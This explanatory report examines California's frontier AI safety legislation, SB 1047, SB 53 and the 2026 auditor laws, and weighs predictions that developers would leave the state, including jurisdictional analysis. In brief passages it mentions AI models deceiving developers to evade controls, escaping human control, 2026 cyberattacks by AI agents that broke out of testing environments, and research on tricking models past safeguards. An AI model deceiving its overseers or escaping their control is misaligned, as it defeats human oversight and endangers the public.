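# Would California AI Safety Laws Drive Frontier Developers Out of the State?

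## What did SB 1047 propose, and what has California enacted since?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed legal safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day. Opponents predicted that AI companies would leave the state or stop offering models there. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed Wiener's milder SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In September 2026 he signed two more laws, about the auditors of AI systems.

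### Frontier models and their developers

Lawmakers use the term "frontier model" for the few general-purpose AI models so capable that they might do exceptional harm, such as many deaths or a billion dollars of damage, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The paper adds that such models are hard to define in law, because a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models.

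California's legislators used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model, to define frontier models. They did so because, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), progress in AI has come mostly from scaling up training resources, so the most advanced models are generally those trained with the most compute. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, the size at which SB 1047 would have begun to regulate clusters, would take about eleven and a half days at that speed to reach the threshold.

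Only a handful of models have crossed that threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, which cites analysts who project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of the developers are based in California. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025), an Associated Press story in The Independent, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the state's main makers of such systems. Developers elsewhere include the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 the Assembly committee listed as an example of a frontier model.

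People in this debate often cite a larger number: 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California. The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) attributes the count to the governor's office. The Associated Press story reports that all 32 fall under SB 53, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold that only a handful of models exceed. The figure is a fair measure of how much AI business the state could lose, but a poor measure of how many companies either bill would regulate.

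### What SB 1047 would have required

The final, enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to two kinds of "covered models". The first was any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. The second was any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds each year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

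The duties also applied to "derivatives" of a covered model, which included unmodified copies, copies with smaller modifications and copies built into other software. This mattered most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. These developers would have had to take reasonable care that other people's copies did not cause a critical harm, but they would have needed to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

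"Critical harm" had a narrow meaning:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

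Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Several of SB 1047's duties would have applied before training began. The bill required a developer to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. The developer also had to adopt a written safety and security protocol that set out testing procedures and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The bill made senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer would have published a redacted copy of the protocol, and the Attorney General could have demanded the full one.

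A second set of requirements applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to use inside the company.

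Much therefore depended on the words "reasonable" and "unreasonable", which the bill did not quantify. A court would have weighed the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with those of other developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. Legal standards of this kind are common and can tighten as industry practice improves, but a company cannot know in advance exactly what the standard requires.

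Once a model was in use, SB 1047 would have required its developer to file a yearly compliance statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. From 1 January 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included theft of a model's parameters or a critical failure of its controls, even if no one was hurt, provided the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The bill would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks from retaliation for reporting concerns to the state. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to verify, among other duties, the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered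 model.

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill through civil suits. The largest penalties would have applied only to violations that caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A first such violation could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later ones up to 30 percent. For a model that just met the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million; for a $1 billion training run, they would have been $100 million and $300 million.

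Besides penalties, the Attorney General could have sought monetary damages, punitive damages, legal fees and court orders, such as an injunction against a release. The bill would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its users. Courts would have had to disregard corporate forms and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would frustrate recovery.

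### What SB 53 requires

In his veto, Newsom objected mainly to rules based on a model's size. He then asked a group of experts for an alternative. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. It reported in June 2025, and Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around its emphasis on transparency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described that emphasis as partly a response to the controversy over SB 1047, and noted that the new proposal left out some of the old bill's most disputed provisions, such as liability for developers.

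Amendments narrowed SB 53 further in the legislature. According to the Assembly committee, they removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026).

The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other modifications. There is no minimum training cost. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

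Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and any role outside evaluators played. "Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model assisting with weapons, engaging in criminal conduct without supervision, or escaping human control.

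SB 53's central duty applies only to large developers. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, secures unreleased models and responds to incidents. The company chooses the content, and the state can then hold the company to it. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. Much of SB 53 requires what the major developers were already doing voluntarily. The legislature noted in the act that they were already publishing such frameworks, though not all of them did so consistently or in enough detail.

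Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four categories of incident apply only if someone has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has materialised. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026), advocates of stricter rules want a lower reporting threshold that would cover episodes like the 2026 cyberattacks by AI agents that had broken out of testing environments.

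The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek it, and only from large frontier developers. The law protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents from retaliation, but it does not protect contractors.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; the developer publishes its risk assessment |
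| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care, as judged by a court | The developer's own published framework |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even without actual harm | Within 15 days, mostly after actual harm; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost for a first harmful violation, 30% for later ones | 1 million dollars per violation |
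| Damages and injunctions for the state | Yes | None in the act |
| Duties on computing-cluster operators | Customer checks and shutdown capability | None |

The committee called SB 53 "very light-touch", and the table supports that description. The provisions that survived from SB 1047 mostly cover publication, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 drops the release ban, the audits and the open-ended liability, which gave developers the strongest reasons to consider leaving. If a company stays in California under SB 53, that shows it can accept disclosure duties and a capped fine, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company would have done under SB 1047.

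A developer's legal exposure in California also extends beyond the million-dollar cap, because SB 53 leaves other state laws in place. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, reports that the suit is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, and quotes a legal fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology who considers both arguments novel and untested.

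### The 2026 additions

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which regulate AI auditors rather than AI companies. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029 anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" must first register. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems required for compliance with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of qualified bodies that the state designates as independent verification organisations. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes, though an audit can help a company limit its liability for AI harms.

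A July 2026 Illinois law does require large developers to have a yearly audit. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups that law with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as three state regimes built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California may yet follow. Nine days after signing the auditor laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed them up, with the criteria for verification organisations due by 1 May 2027 and the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). On 18 November he released recommendations from a panel of experts that would bring back much of what SB 53 had dropped, including mandatory independent testing and a proven ability to shut models down. Some of the recommendations go beyond SB 1047. CalMatters' *Newsom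 touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a power for state officials to order an emergency shutdown and limits on using AI to design AI. None of the recommendations is law, and legislators cannot introduce bills until they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

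## What did opponents predict would happen?

Opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would drive AI out of California. They were making five different predictions, often in the same letter:

- AI companies would incorporate or base themselves in other places.
- Engineers and founders would move away.
- Developers would withhold models from people in California.
- Developers would stop releasing open-weight models.
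- New AI companies would start elsewhere.

Any of these predictions could come true without the others. A developer could keep its headquarters in San Francisco but withhold a model from Californians, or move to Texas and keep selling in California. Ending open-weight releases would not count as leaving the state, and it would affect users everywhere.

### Companies leaving and models withheld

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose Democrat and her party's senior member on the House Science Committee, warned Wiener in a letter of 7 August 2024 of "a real risk" that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

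Her only example was Meta's then-recent decision to withhold advanced multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text, from Europe. A company can withhold a product without moving any employees, so the example is not evidence that developers would relocate. She also used the word "incorporate", but a company can change its legal home without moving any jobs, and many companies with headquarters in California are already incorporated in Delaware.

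In a letter of 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which held investments in nearly 100 AI developers, said the bill could be "another government decision that pushes tech companies out of California". Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, was replying to Wiener, who had written that the Bay Area would keep its importance in technology.

He based part of this prediction on the shutdown requirement. He argued that developers could not be sure before training whether the bill would cover a model, so they would have to build a shutdown capability into every model, and hackers could exploit that capability. To avoid choosing between vulnerable models and large penalties, developers would probably work outside California, where he contended the bill would not reach them.

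Ramaswamy's evidence that companies leave California was mixed. He named Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built major facilities in other states. Apple's project was a new campus in North Carolina, so the company was expanding rather than leaving. For HP, he cited a news report about Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a separate company. According to the headline, that company moved to Houston to save costs and recruit talent. Tesla did announce a move from Palo Alto to Austin. These cases show that large technology companies can leave California, but not that regulation was the cause. None of them involved a law like SB 1047.

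Ramaswamy pointed to Apple and Meta, which had both announced that they would withhold AI products from the European Union because of its rules. Meta was vaguer about California. ThePrint reported that Meta told Wiener the bill threatened to make the state unfavourable to developing and deploying AI. This could mean relocating or withholding products, and it didn't commit Meta to either.

Lofgren and Ramaswamy both wrote their letters before Wiener amended the bill in mid-August, so their predictions were about a harsher bill than the one that reached Newsom. Ramaswamy had objected at length to criminal liability for false safety certifications and to the powers of a proposed Frontier Model Division. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reported that Wiener removed both. Ramaswamy also objected that the bill covered fine-tuned models whatever they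 cost to make, and the enrolled text set a $10 million minimum. The audits, the shutdown duty and the civil penalties remained.

### Engineers, founders and new companies

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August, after the amendments. In the letter (OpenAI, 2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. He approvingly quoted Lofgren's warning about companies and added his own prediction that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state".

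Kwon endorsed Lofgren's view that there was a risk of companies leaving California if the bill passed. He did not write that OpenAI would leave. Some press coverage reported a stronger claim than his. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, reported that OpenAI was claiming companies would leave.

The same Bloomberg story about the letter contained the most concrete sign that a frontier developer might act on the argument. Citing one anonymous person familiar with OpenAI's real estate plans, Bloomberg reported that the company had paused conversations about expanding its San Francisco offices amid concerns about regulatory uncertainty in California. Kwon did not mention office plans in the letter.

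Even if the source was right, OpenAI had only paused talks about expanding in the city. It had not cancelled a lease or moved staff, and the reported concern was the state's regulatory landscape in general. A company that opposes a bill also has a reason to let such news out while legislators are deciding. The report is some evidence that OpenAI considered regulation in its planning, but very little evidence that it was preparing to leave.

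Engine (2024), an advocacy group for startups, came closest to predicting that new firms would start elsewhere. Its policy director, Nathan Lindfors, objected that the bill as it stood on 6 August required a safety determination before training, when no one could yet test the model. Potential developers, who might soon include startups, could respond by doing other work or by developing models outside California. If they gave up model development, California would gain nothing from being an attractive place to live, and startups everywhere would have fewer models to choose from.

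The bill was aimed at very expensive models, so Engine and Andreessen Horowitz had to explain why it would affect small companies. Lindfors argued that computing costs would fall and that regulators might move the thresholds. Ramaswamy added that many AI startups had already raised well over $100 million to fund training. Neither point fits the enrolled bill very well. The bill measured spending on computing power for one model, not total funds raised. And because a newly trained model had to exceed both the cost and compute thresholds, falling prices would have exempted some models. The startups had a better argument about indirect effects, since many of them build on models that larger companies release.

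Ramaswamy also cited figures suggesting that California was already losing ground. The state ranked ninth in the country for new technology businesses in 2023, and San Francisco and San Jose both lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. AI investment was nevertheless concentrated in the Bay Area, where AI startups received $27.4 billion in 2023, 52.6 percent of the world total, according to Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which itself opposed SB 1047.

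### An end to open-weight releases

Lofgren was more definite about the bill's effect on open models than about companies leaving. She argued that SB 1047 would hold the original developer liable when somebody else misused a model, and that the "natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models". She expected smaller companies to suffer most because they depend on bigger companies publishing advanced models. She also feared that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

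Other critics shared the concern about open models but did not predict that developers would leave the state. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or distribute open software and models, supported the goal of responsible AI development but asked for changes to protect the open-source community. On 22 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) warned that the bill could deter small businesses from building AI tools on open models.

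Wiener replied that developers would have to be able to shut down only the models in their own possession. The enrolled text confirms this, but it kept developers' duty of reasonable care over other people's copies, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. His answer therefore did not resolve the worry about liability. Of the five predictions, this one follows most directly from what the bill required and has the least to do with where a company is based.

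### The Encina analysis

The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of business groups against the bill, publicised a study that tried to quantify the threat. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) summarised the study, a short set of slides by the consulting firm Encina Advisors dated 12 August 2024, just before the amendments.

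Encina's main conclusion was that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries "will cease operations or will move out of state" because of SB 1047. It then acknowledged that quantifying the loss was difficult, because the industry was so new. What it offered instead were 2023 totals for one sector in California:

| Measure | Sector total, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Establishments | 3,496 |
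| Jobs | 111,259 |
| Wages | $24.0 billion |
| Average annual wage | $215,968 |
| State income tax, if every worker filed as single | About $1.86 billion |

Encina did not estimate what share of the sector would leave, so these totals do not forecast how much the state would lose. If 1 percent of the jobs left, the state would lose about 1,100 jobs and, at average pay, about $19 million a year in income tax. If half left, it would lose about 55,600 jobs and $930 million a year.

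The sector is also much wider than AI. It is a standard statistical category for research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology. Encina chose it because it includes many AI research companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also includes laboratories that have nothing to do with AI. For comparison, Anthropic told Wiener that summer that it employed hundreds of people in California.

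Some of the other figures need similar care:

- **Capital gains tax.** California's revenue from this tax rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years. Encina called that a 32 percent increase, and CalChamber repeated the figure, but the increase is 132 percent. Encina conceded that AI companies produced only a portion of the revenue and did not estimate how much.
- **Job postings.** Encina cited one source that credited Bay Area companies with 59 percent of AI-related job postings in the United States, and another that put all of California at about 15 percent. CalChamber passed on only the 59 percent.
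- **Leading companies.** Encina took the count of 32 California companies in the top 50 from a Forbes list of promising privately held AI companies. Google and Meta are publicly traded, so the list could not include two of the developers most likely to fall under the bill.

Encina offered little evidence that companies would leave at all. It argued, based on an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, that startups could not be sure the bill exempted them. It cited research on tricking models into ignoring their safeguards as evidence that large developers might be unable to rule out an unreasonable risk. It reasoned that moving to another state "could be attractive" because other American cities already had AI companies and moving there would cost less than going abroad. The slides contain no survey of companies, no comparison between the cost of moving and the cost of complying, and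 no analysis of what happened after any earlier California law.

Encina counted what California had at stake and asserted that the state would lose much of it. CalChamber's own wording was more careful, presenting the jobs and taxes as the potential fallout "if" companies left. A state that collects so much tax from a few highly paid workers has reason to worry about even a small chance of losing them, but Encina offered no way to tell how large that chance was.

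### What supporters replied

Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, writing that opponents make such claims whenever California regulates to protect the public, and had made them about its data privacy law. He added that the predictions had "consistently proven false" and that California was still the world's centre of technological innovation. Later that month he dismissed the idea of companies fleeing as a "tired argument", Brice reported.

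A history of false alarms is a good reason to doubt the next warning, but the strength of that reason depends on how similar the laws are, and Wiener did not compare them. Someone could have been wrong about the privacy law and still have been right about SB 1047, because the privacy law regulates how companies handle personal data, while SB 1047 could have prevented a company from releasing its main product, with penalties that grew with the cost of training it.

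Wiener also argued that leaving the state would not free a company from the bill's duties. They applied to companies doing business in California, he wrote, so a company could avoid them only by doing no business in the world's fifth-largest economy. Ramaswamy had read the earlier text the opposite way. Either reading makes one of Lofgren's two warnings much weaker. If Ramaswamy was right, a developer could escape the duties by relocating, but one that stayed in California would gain nothing by withholding its models there. If Wiener was right, relocating would achieve nothing unless the company also gave up all its California business.

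Supporters also argued that opponents overstated the burden. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis that the bill's requirements "are not onerous", partly because of the $100 million threshold. Wiener noted that the largest developers had already promised the White House and governments meeting in Seoul to do similar safety work. Opponents could fairly answer that a promise carries less legal risk than a duty the Attorney General can enforce.

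Anthropic, one of the developers, came close to agreeing with the supporters. Earlier in the summer it had declined to support the bill without substantial changes. After the August amendments made many of those changes, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the governor that the company was now much less worried about the bill hindering innovation. According to Brice, Anthropic remained wary of overly broad enforcement and expansive reporting requirements.

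Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, also cautiously supported the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). He did so even though he had announced Tesla's move to Texas, one of Ramaswamy's examples of companies leaving California. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. The companies that knew most about the costs of compliance therefore disagreed about whether those costs were worth bearing. That disagreement makes it less likely that frontier developers would leave en masse, though one or two could still leave.

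### How much the argument weighed with Newsom

Much of the pressure on Newsom came from his own party. The House Science Committee Democrats list the eight California House Democrats who wrote to him on 15 August, and Brice reported that they urged a veto. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi was among the critics who argued that the bill would "kill California tech", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

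Newsom had voiced a similar fear at an AI event in San Francisco, probably the summit that the state held with Stanford and Berkeley on 29 May. "I don't want to cede this space to other states or other countries," he said, according to PYMNTS. He warned that overregulation could put California "in a perilous position".

Newsom returned to the theme at a Salesforce conference on 17 September, while the bill awaited his decision. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that he was worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and its chilling effect, "particularly in the open source community". The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that he also spoke of a deep sense of responsibility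 to address the more extreme concerns about AI. These remarks are about losing a lead and discouraging open development, and he did not name any company that might leave.

Newsom's veto message (2024) gave the argument much less space. He cited a count of 32 leading AI companies, apparently the Forbes figure described more grandly. He credited the state's lead to its research institutions, workforce and intellectual freedom, which a safety law would not obviously remove. He warned that the bill might curtail innovation but did not write that companies would move or withhold their products.

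His main objection was to rules based on a model's size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He added that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

Not all of these objections were arguments for a lighter law. Newsom wanted a law based on risk, which might have spared some uses of large models but could also have covered small companies that SB 1047 did not, the same companies that Engine and Encina feared would leave. Newsom also rejected OpenAI's central argument that frontier safety should be left to the federal government. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

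Newsom did not justify the veto by predicting that companies would leave. He plainly worried about California's lead in AI, though, and that worry may have influenced his decision more than his explanation showed. Fei-Fei Li, one of the experts he then asked for an alternative, had vocally opposed the bill, warning that it would harm American innovation (Fortune, 2024). In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener did not mention the threat of an exodus, which he had spent much of August rebutting.

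## Would leaving California have put a developer outside the bill?

Leaving California would probably not have put a developer outside SB 1047 if it kept selling its models in the state. If a company had moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin but kept its Californian customers, the California Attorney General could still have sued it over the models it offered them. If it had moved its training too, it would have had a serious argument against the duties that applied before training. Only a company that gave up its customers, staff and offices in California could have been fairly confident of escaping the bill.

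The bill had no clause on where it applied. To decide whether it covered a developer that had left California, a court would have had to rely on general law about suing out-of-state companies, interpreting California statutes and protecting interstate trade. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court ever decided the question, and any answer is a prediction.

### What the two texts say about location

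Wiener assured Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that "doing business in California" triggered the duties. The text the Legislature passed less than three weeks later contains no such trigger. It defines a developer as a person that initially trains a covered model, or that fine-tunes one heavily enough to cross the bill's thresholds. It does not mention where the training takes place, where the company is based or who buys the model. Read literally, it would have covered a Texas company that trained a model in Texas for use only by Texans. The text also has no clause supporting Ramaswamy's opposite view, that developers could avoid the bill by working elsewhere.

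The bill used the words "in the state" only in its definition of critical infrastructure, which covered systems whose failure would seriously damage security, public health or the economy in California. A cyberattack on the Texas power grid would therefore have counted as a critical harm only if the effects on Californians were serious. The bill did not require its other critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, to affect California.

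An earlier version had defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, with a list of exceptions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) says the committee replaced this definition because the exceptions created loopholes and because it wanted to focus on the people in a position to comply. That explanation did not mention geography, but the old wording would have made a California company the developer of a model it owned, even if another firm had trained it abroad. The new wording tied developer status to training, which can happen anywhere.

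California's legislature had already written a territorial clause into an earlier law, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. The act applies to a for-profit company that "does business in the State of California" and meets one of several thresholds for revenue or data. It protects only California residents, and it exempts the collection and sale of data when every aspect of that conduct takes place outside the state. The act does not define "does business", so lawyers often borrow the definition in state tax law, which covers actively engaging in any transaction for profit. A company with paying subscribers in Los Angeles could hardly argue that it did no business in California.

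SB 53 has no equivalent clause. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer solely by its training of models. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, without requiring that party to be in California.

Read charitably, Wiener's letter described the result he expected general law to produce. The letter would not have helped the state much in court, because California judges look for the intent of the legislature as a whole and generally give little weight to one member's account of a bill, even its author's.

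### Could California have sued a company based elsewhere?

The Attorney General would first have needed a court with power over the company, or personal jurisdiction. The US Constitution allows a state's courts two kinds. General jurisdiction covers any claim, wherever the events took place, but a state's courts normally have it only over companies that are incorporated or have their principal place of business in that state. Specific jurisdiction extends to companies based elsewhere, but only for claims that arise from or relate to the company's own dealings with the state.

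Relocation would therefore have limited the claims California could bring against a developer. The state can sue a company headquartered in San Francisco over a model it trained in Texas and sold only in Japan, if California law covers what the company did. Once the headquarters moves to Texas, California has to connect each claim to something the company did in the state or directed at the state.

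In August 2024, it was unclear how strong that connection had to be for online businesses. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, later resolved much of the question in *Briskin v. Shopify*, but the case was still pending at the time. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, had used his phone to buy clothes from a retailer that processed payments through Shopify, a Canadian company. He alleged that Shopify had installed tracking software on his phone and collected his data without his consent. Shopify argued that it treated shoppers the same everywhere and had not singled out California.

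A three-judge panel accepted that defence, but a larger panel of the same court rejected it in April 2025. It held that a company's contacts with a state need only be the company's own choice, rather than random or accidental, and that the company does not have to target that state more than others. Briskin alleged that Shopify knew his phone was in California.

A developer that sells chatbot subscriptions has a closer relationship with its California customers than Shopify had with Briskin. It opens accounts for them, charges them and usually knows where they live. If the Attorney General sued it for releasing a dangerous model to those customers, the claim would arise directly from its business in the state.

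A claim that the company had trained the model in Texas without a shutdown capability would have had a less direct connection to California. The state would probably have relied on *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), in which the US Supreme Court let two states hear suits over crashes within their borders even though Ford had designed, built and first sold the cars elsewhere. Ford sold the same models of car in those states, and the court found that connection close enough for the suits to go ahead there. A developer would be in a similar position if it sold its model to Californians, but not if it kept the model away from them.

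However, jurisdiction only allows a court to hear the case against the company. A California judge can hear a dispute about a crash in Nevada and decide it under Nevada law, so the state would still have had to show that SB 1047 governed what the company had done.

### Would the bill have covered training in another state?

California courts presume that the legislature does not intend a statute to apply to events outside the state. The presumption does not apply if the statute clearly expresses the opposite intention, or if a court can reasonably infer that intention from the statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history.

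The California Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona taught Oracle's customers to use its products, sometimes in California but mostly elsewhere. The court held that California's overtime law covered these nonresidents for the full days and weeks they worked in the state. But they could not use California's Unfair Competition Law to claim overtime for work in other states. Oracle had decided not to pay instructors overtime at its California headquarters, but the court did not think this was enough, because the unlawful act was failing to pay the wages and the agreed facts did not show that this failure occurred in California.

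The outcome in *Sullivan* thus depended more on where the regulated act took place than on where the parties were based. SB 1047 regulated three acts that could take place in different states: starting to train a model without the required precautions, using a dangerous model (even inside the company), and releasing one.

Offering a model to people in California happens at least partly in California, so the presumption would hardly have affected how the release ban applied there. The same is true of internal use by staff in a San Francisco office.

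It is harder to say where a violation in training takes place. If engineers in San Francisco started a training run on computers in Texas without a written safety protocol, the company could argue that the training, and therefore the violation, took place in Texas. The state could answer that the violation was the failure to write the protocol, which happened in San Francisco, where the people responsible for it worked. I find the state's answer more convincing while those people remain in California, but the state could no longer give it if they moved to Texas.

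The state would then have had to overcome the presumption. Its lawyers could have pointed out that the drafters limited one definition to effects "in the state" but left the definition of a developer unlimited, apparently on purpose, and that the bill required courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. The company would have replied that overcoming the presumption requires a clear sign that a law reaches beyond the state, and that silence is not one.

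The company had the better case on the bill's wording alone, but the bill's purpose favored the state. If the duties that applied before training covered only computers and staff in California, a developer could avoid them by training in Nevada and still sell the model to the Californians the bill was meant to protect. A court would probably have avoided that result by reading the bill to cover any model offered in California, wherever it was trained. The court would have had much less reason to extend the bill to models that nobody offered there.

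That reading is close to Wiener's but narrower. If a Texas company had sold an old model to Californians but withheld a new one, Wiener's test would have covered the new model because the company was still doing business in the state. General law might not have covered it, because the company's dealings with California had nothing to do with that model.

A developer in Texas might also not know, when it starts a training run, whether it will ever offer the model in California. If it skipped the precautions required before training, it could not go back and take them later. To keep the option of selling to Californians, it would have had to comply from the start.

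### Would the Constitution have allowed it?

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not interfere too much with that trade even where Congress has passed no law, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly bars states from discriminating against businesses from other states. SB 1047 treated developers alike wherever they were based, so a challenger would have had to argue either that the bill regulated conduct beyond California's borders or that it burdened the national market too heavily.

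Any court would have started with *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2023. California's voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in those states would bear most of the cost of larger pens. The pork producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa and North Carolina. They lost, and all nine justices declined to adopt a general rule against state laws that have large practical effects elsewhere.

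A developer would have answered that SB 1047 differed from California's pork law, which regulated sales in California and let farmers who sold their pork elsewhere ignore it. SB 1047 applied directly to anyone who trained a large model, whether or not they sold it in California. In *Ross*, the pork case, the justices distinguished an older case, *Edgar v. MITE*, because it involved a state law that directly regulated transactions outside the state by people with no connection to it. Read literally, SB 1047 would have done something very similar to a Texas company that trained a model for Texans.

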